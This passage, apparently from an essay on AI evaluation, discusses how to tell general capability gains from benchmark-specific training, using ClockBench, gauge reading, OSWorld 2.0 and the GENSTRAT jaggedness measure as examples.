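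ClockBench can't serve this purpose because companies knew from its launch what to work on. Its results still suggest that general progress isn't a complete explanation, because models with almost the same general capability score differed widely at reading clocks.

A good follow-up would be to test newer models on gauges, which take similar skills to read as clocks but have attracted less attention. Models including GPT-5.4 Thinking did badly on moving gauges. If newer models have improved as much on gauges as on clocks, their vision has probably improved overall, but if only their clock scores have risen, developers probably trained them for clocks.

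To find out whether weaknesses reappear elsewhere, researchers would need to choose the tasks in advance, for instance by sampling them at random from real jobs, because someone who looks for failures will nearly always find some. For example, OSWorld 2.0's designers deliberately made its tasks much longer than those in the original test, and agents did much worse on them.

Researchers also need a measure of unevenness that they can apply to successive models. Mathur and colleagues found that stronger models varied more from question to question, but Gans's prediction is about variation relative to the average. That relative variation could stay the same or fall while the absolute spread grows. Mathur and colleagues also found that combinations of models outperformed any single model. This suggests that some weaknesses differ from model to model, although some of the combinations also used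 more computation.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) measures unevenness across strategic games. It predicts how well a model should play each game from its results on games with similar properties, then treats deviations from these predictions as jaggedness. When the researchers split their data in half, Llama 3.3 70B was the most jagged of nine models in both halves. But the two jaggedness rankings correlated at only 0.57, so the method would have trouble detecting a small change from one model generation to the next.

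AI companies could make part of the question much easier to answer by publishing which skills they trained for. If a model's clock reading improved sharply without any new clock images or exercises in its training, that would be strong evidence for general progress. If it improved only after the company added them, that would support Karpathy's view.
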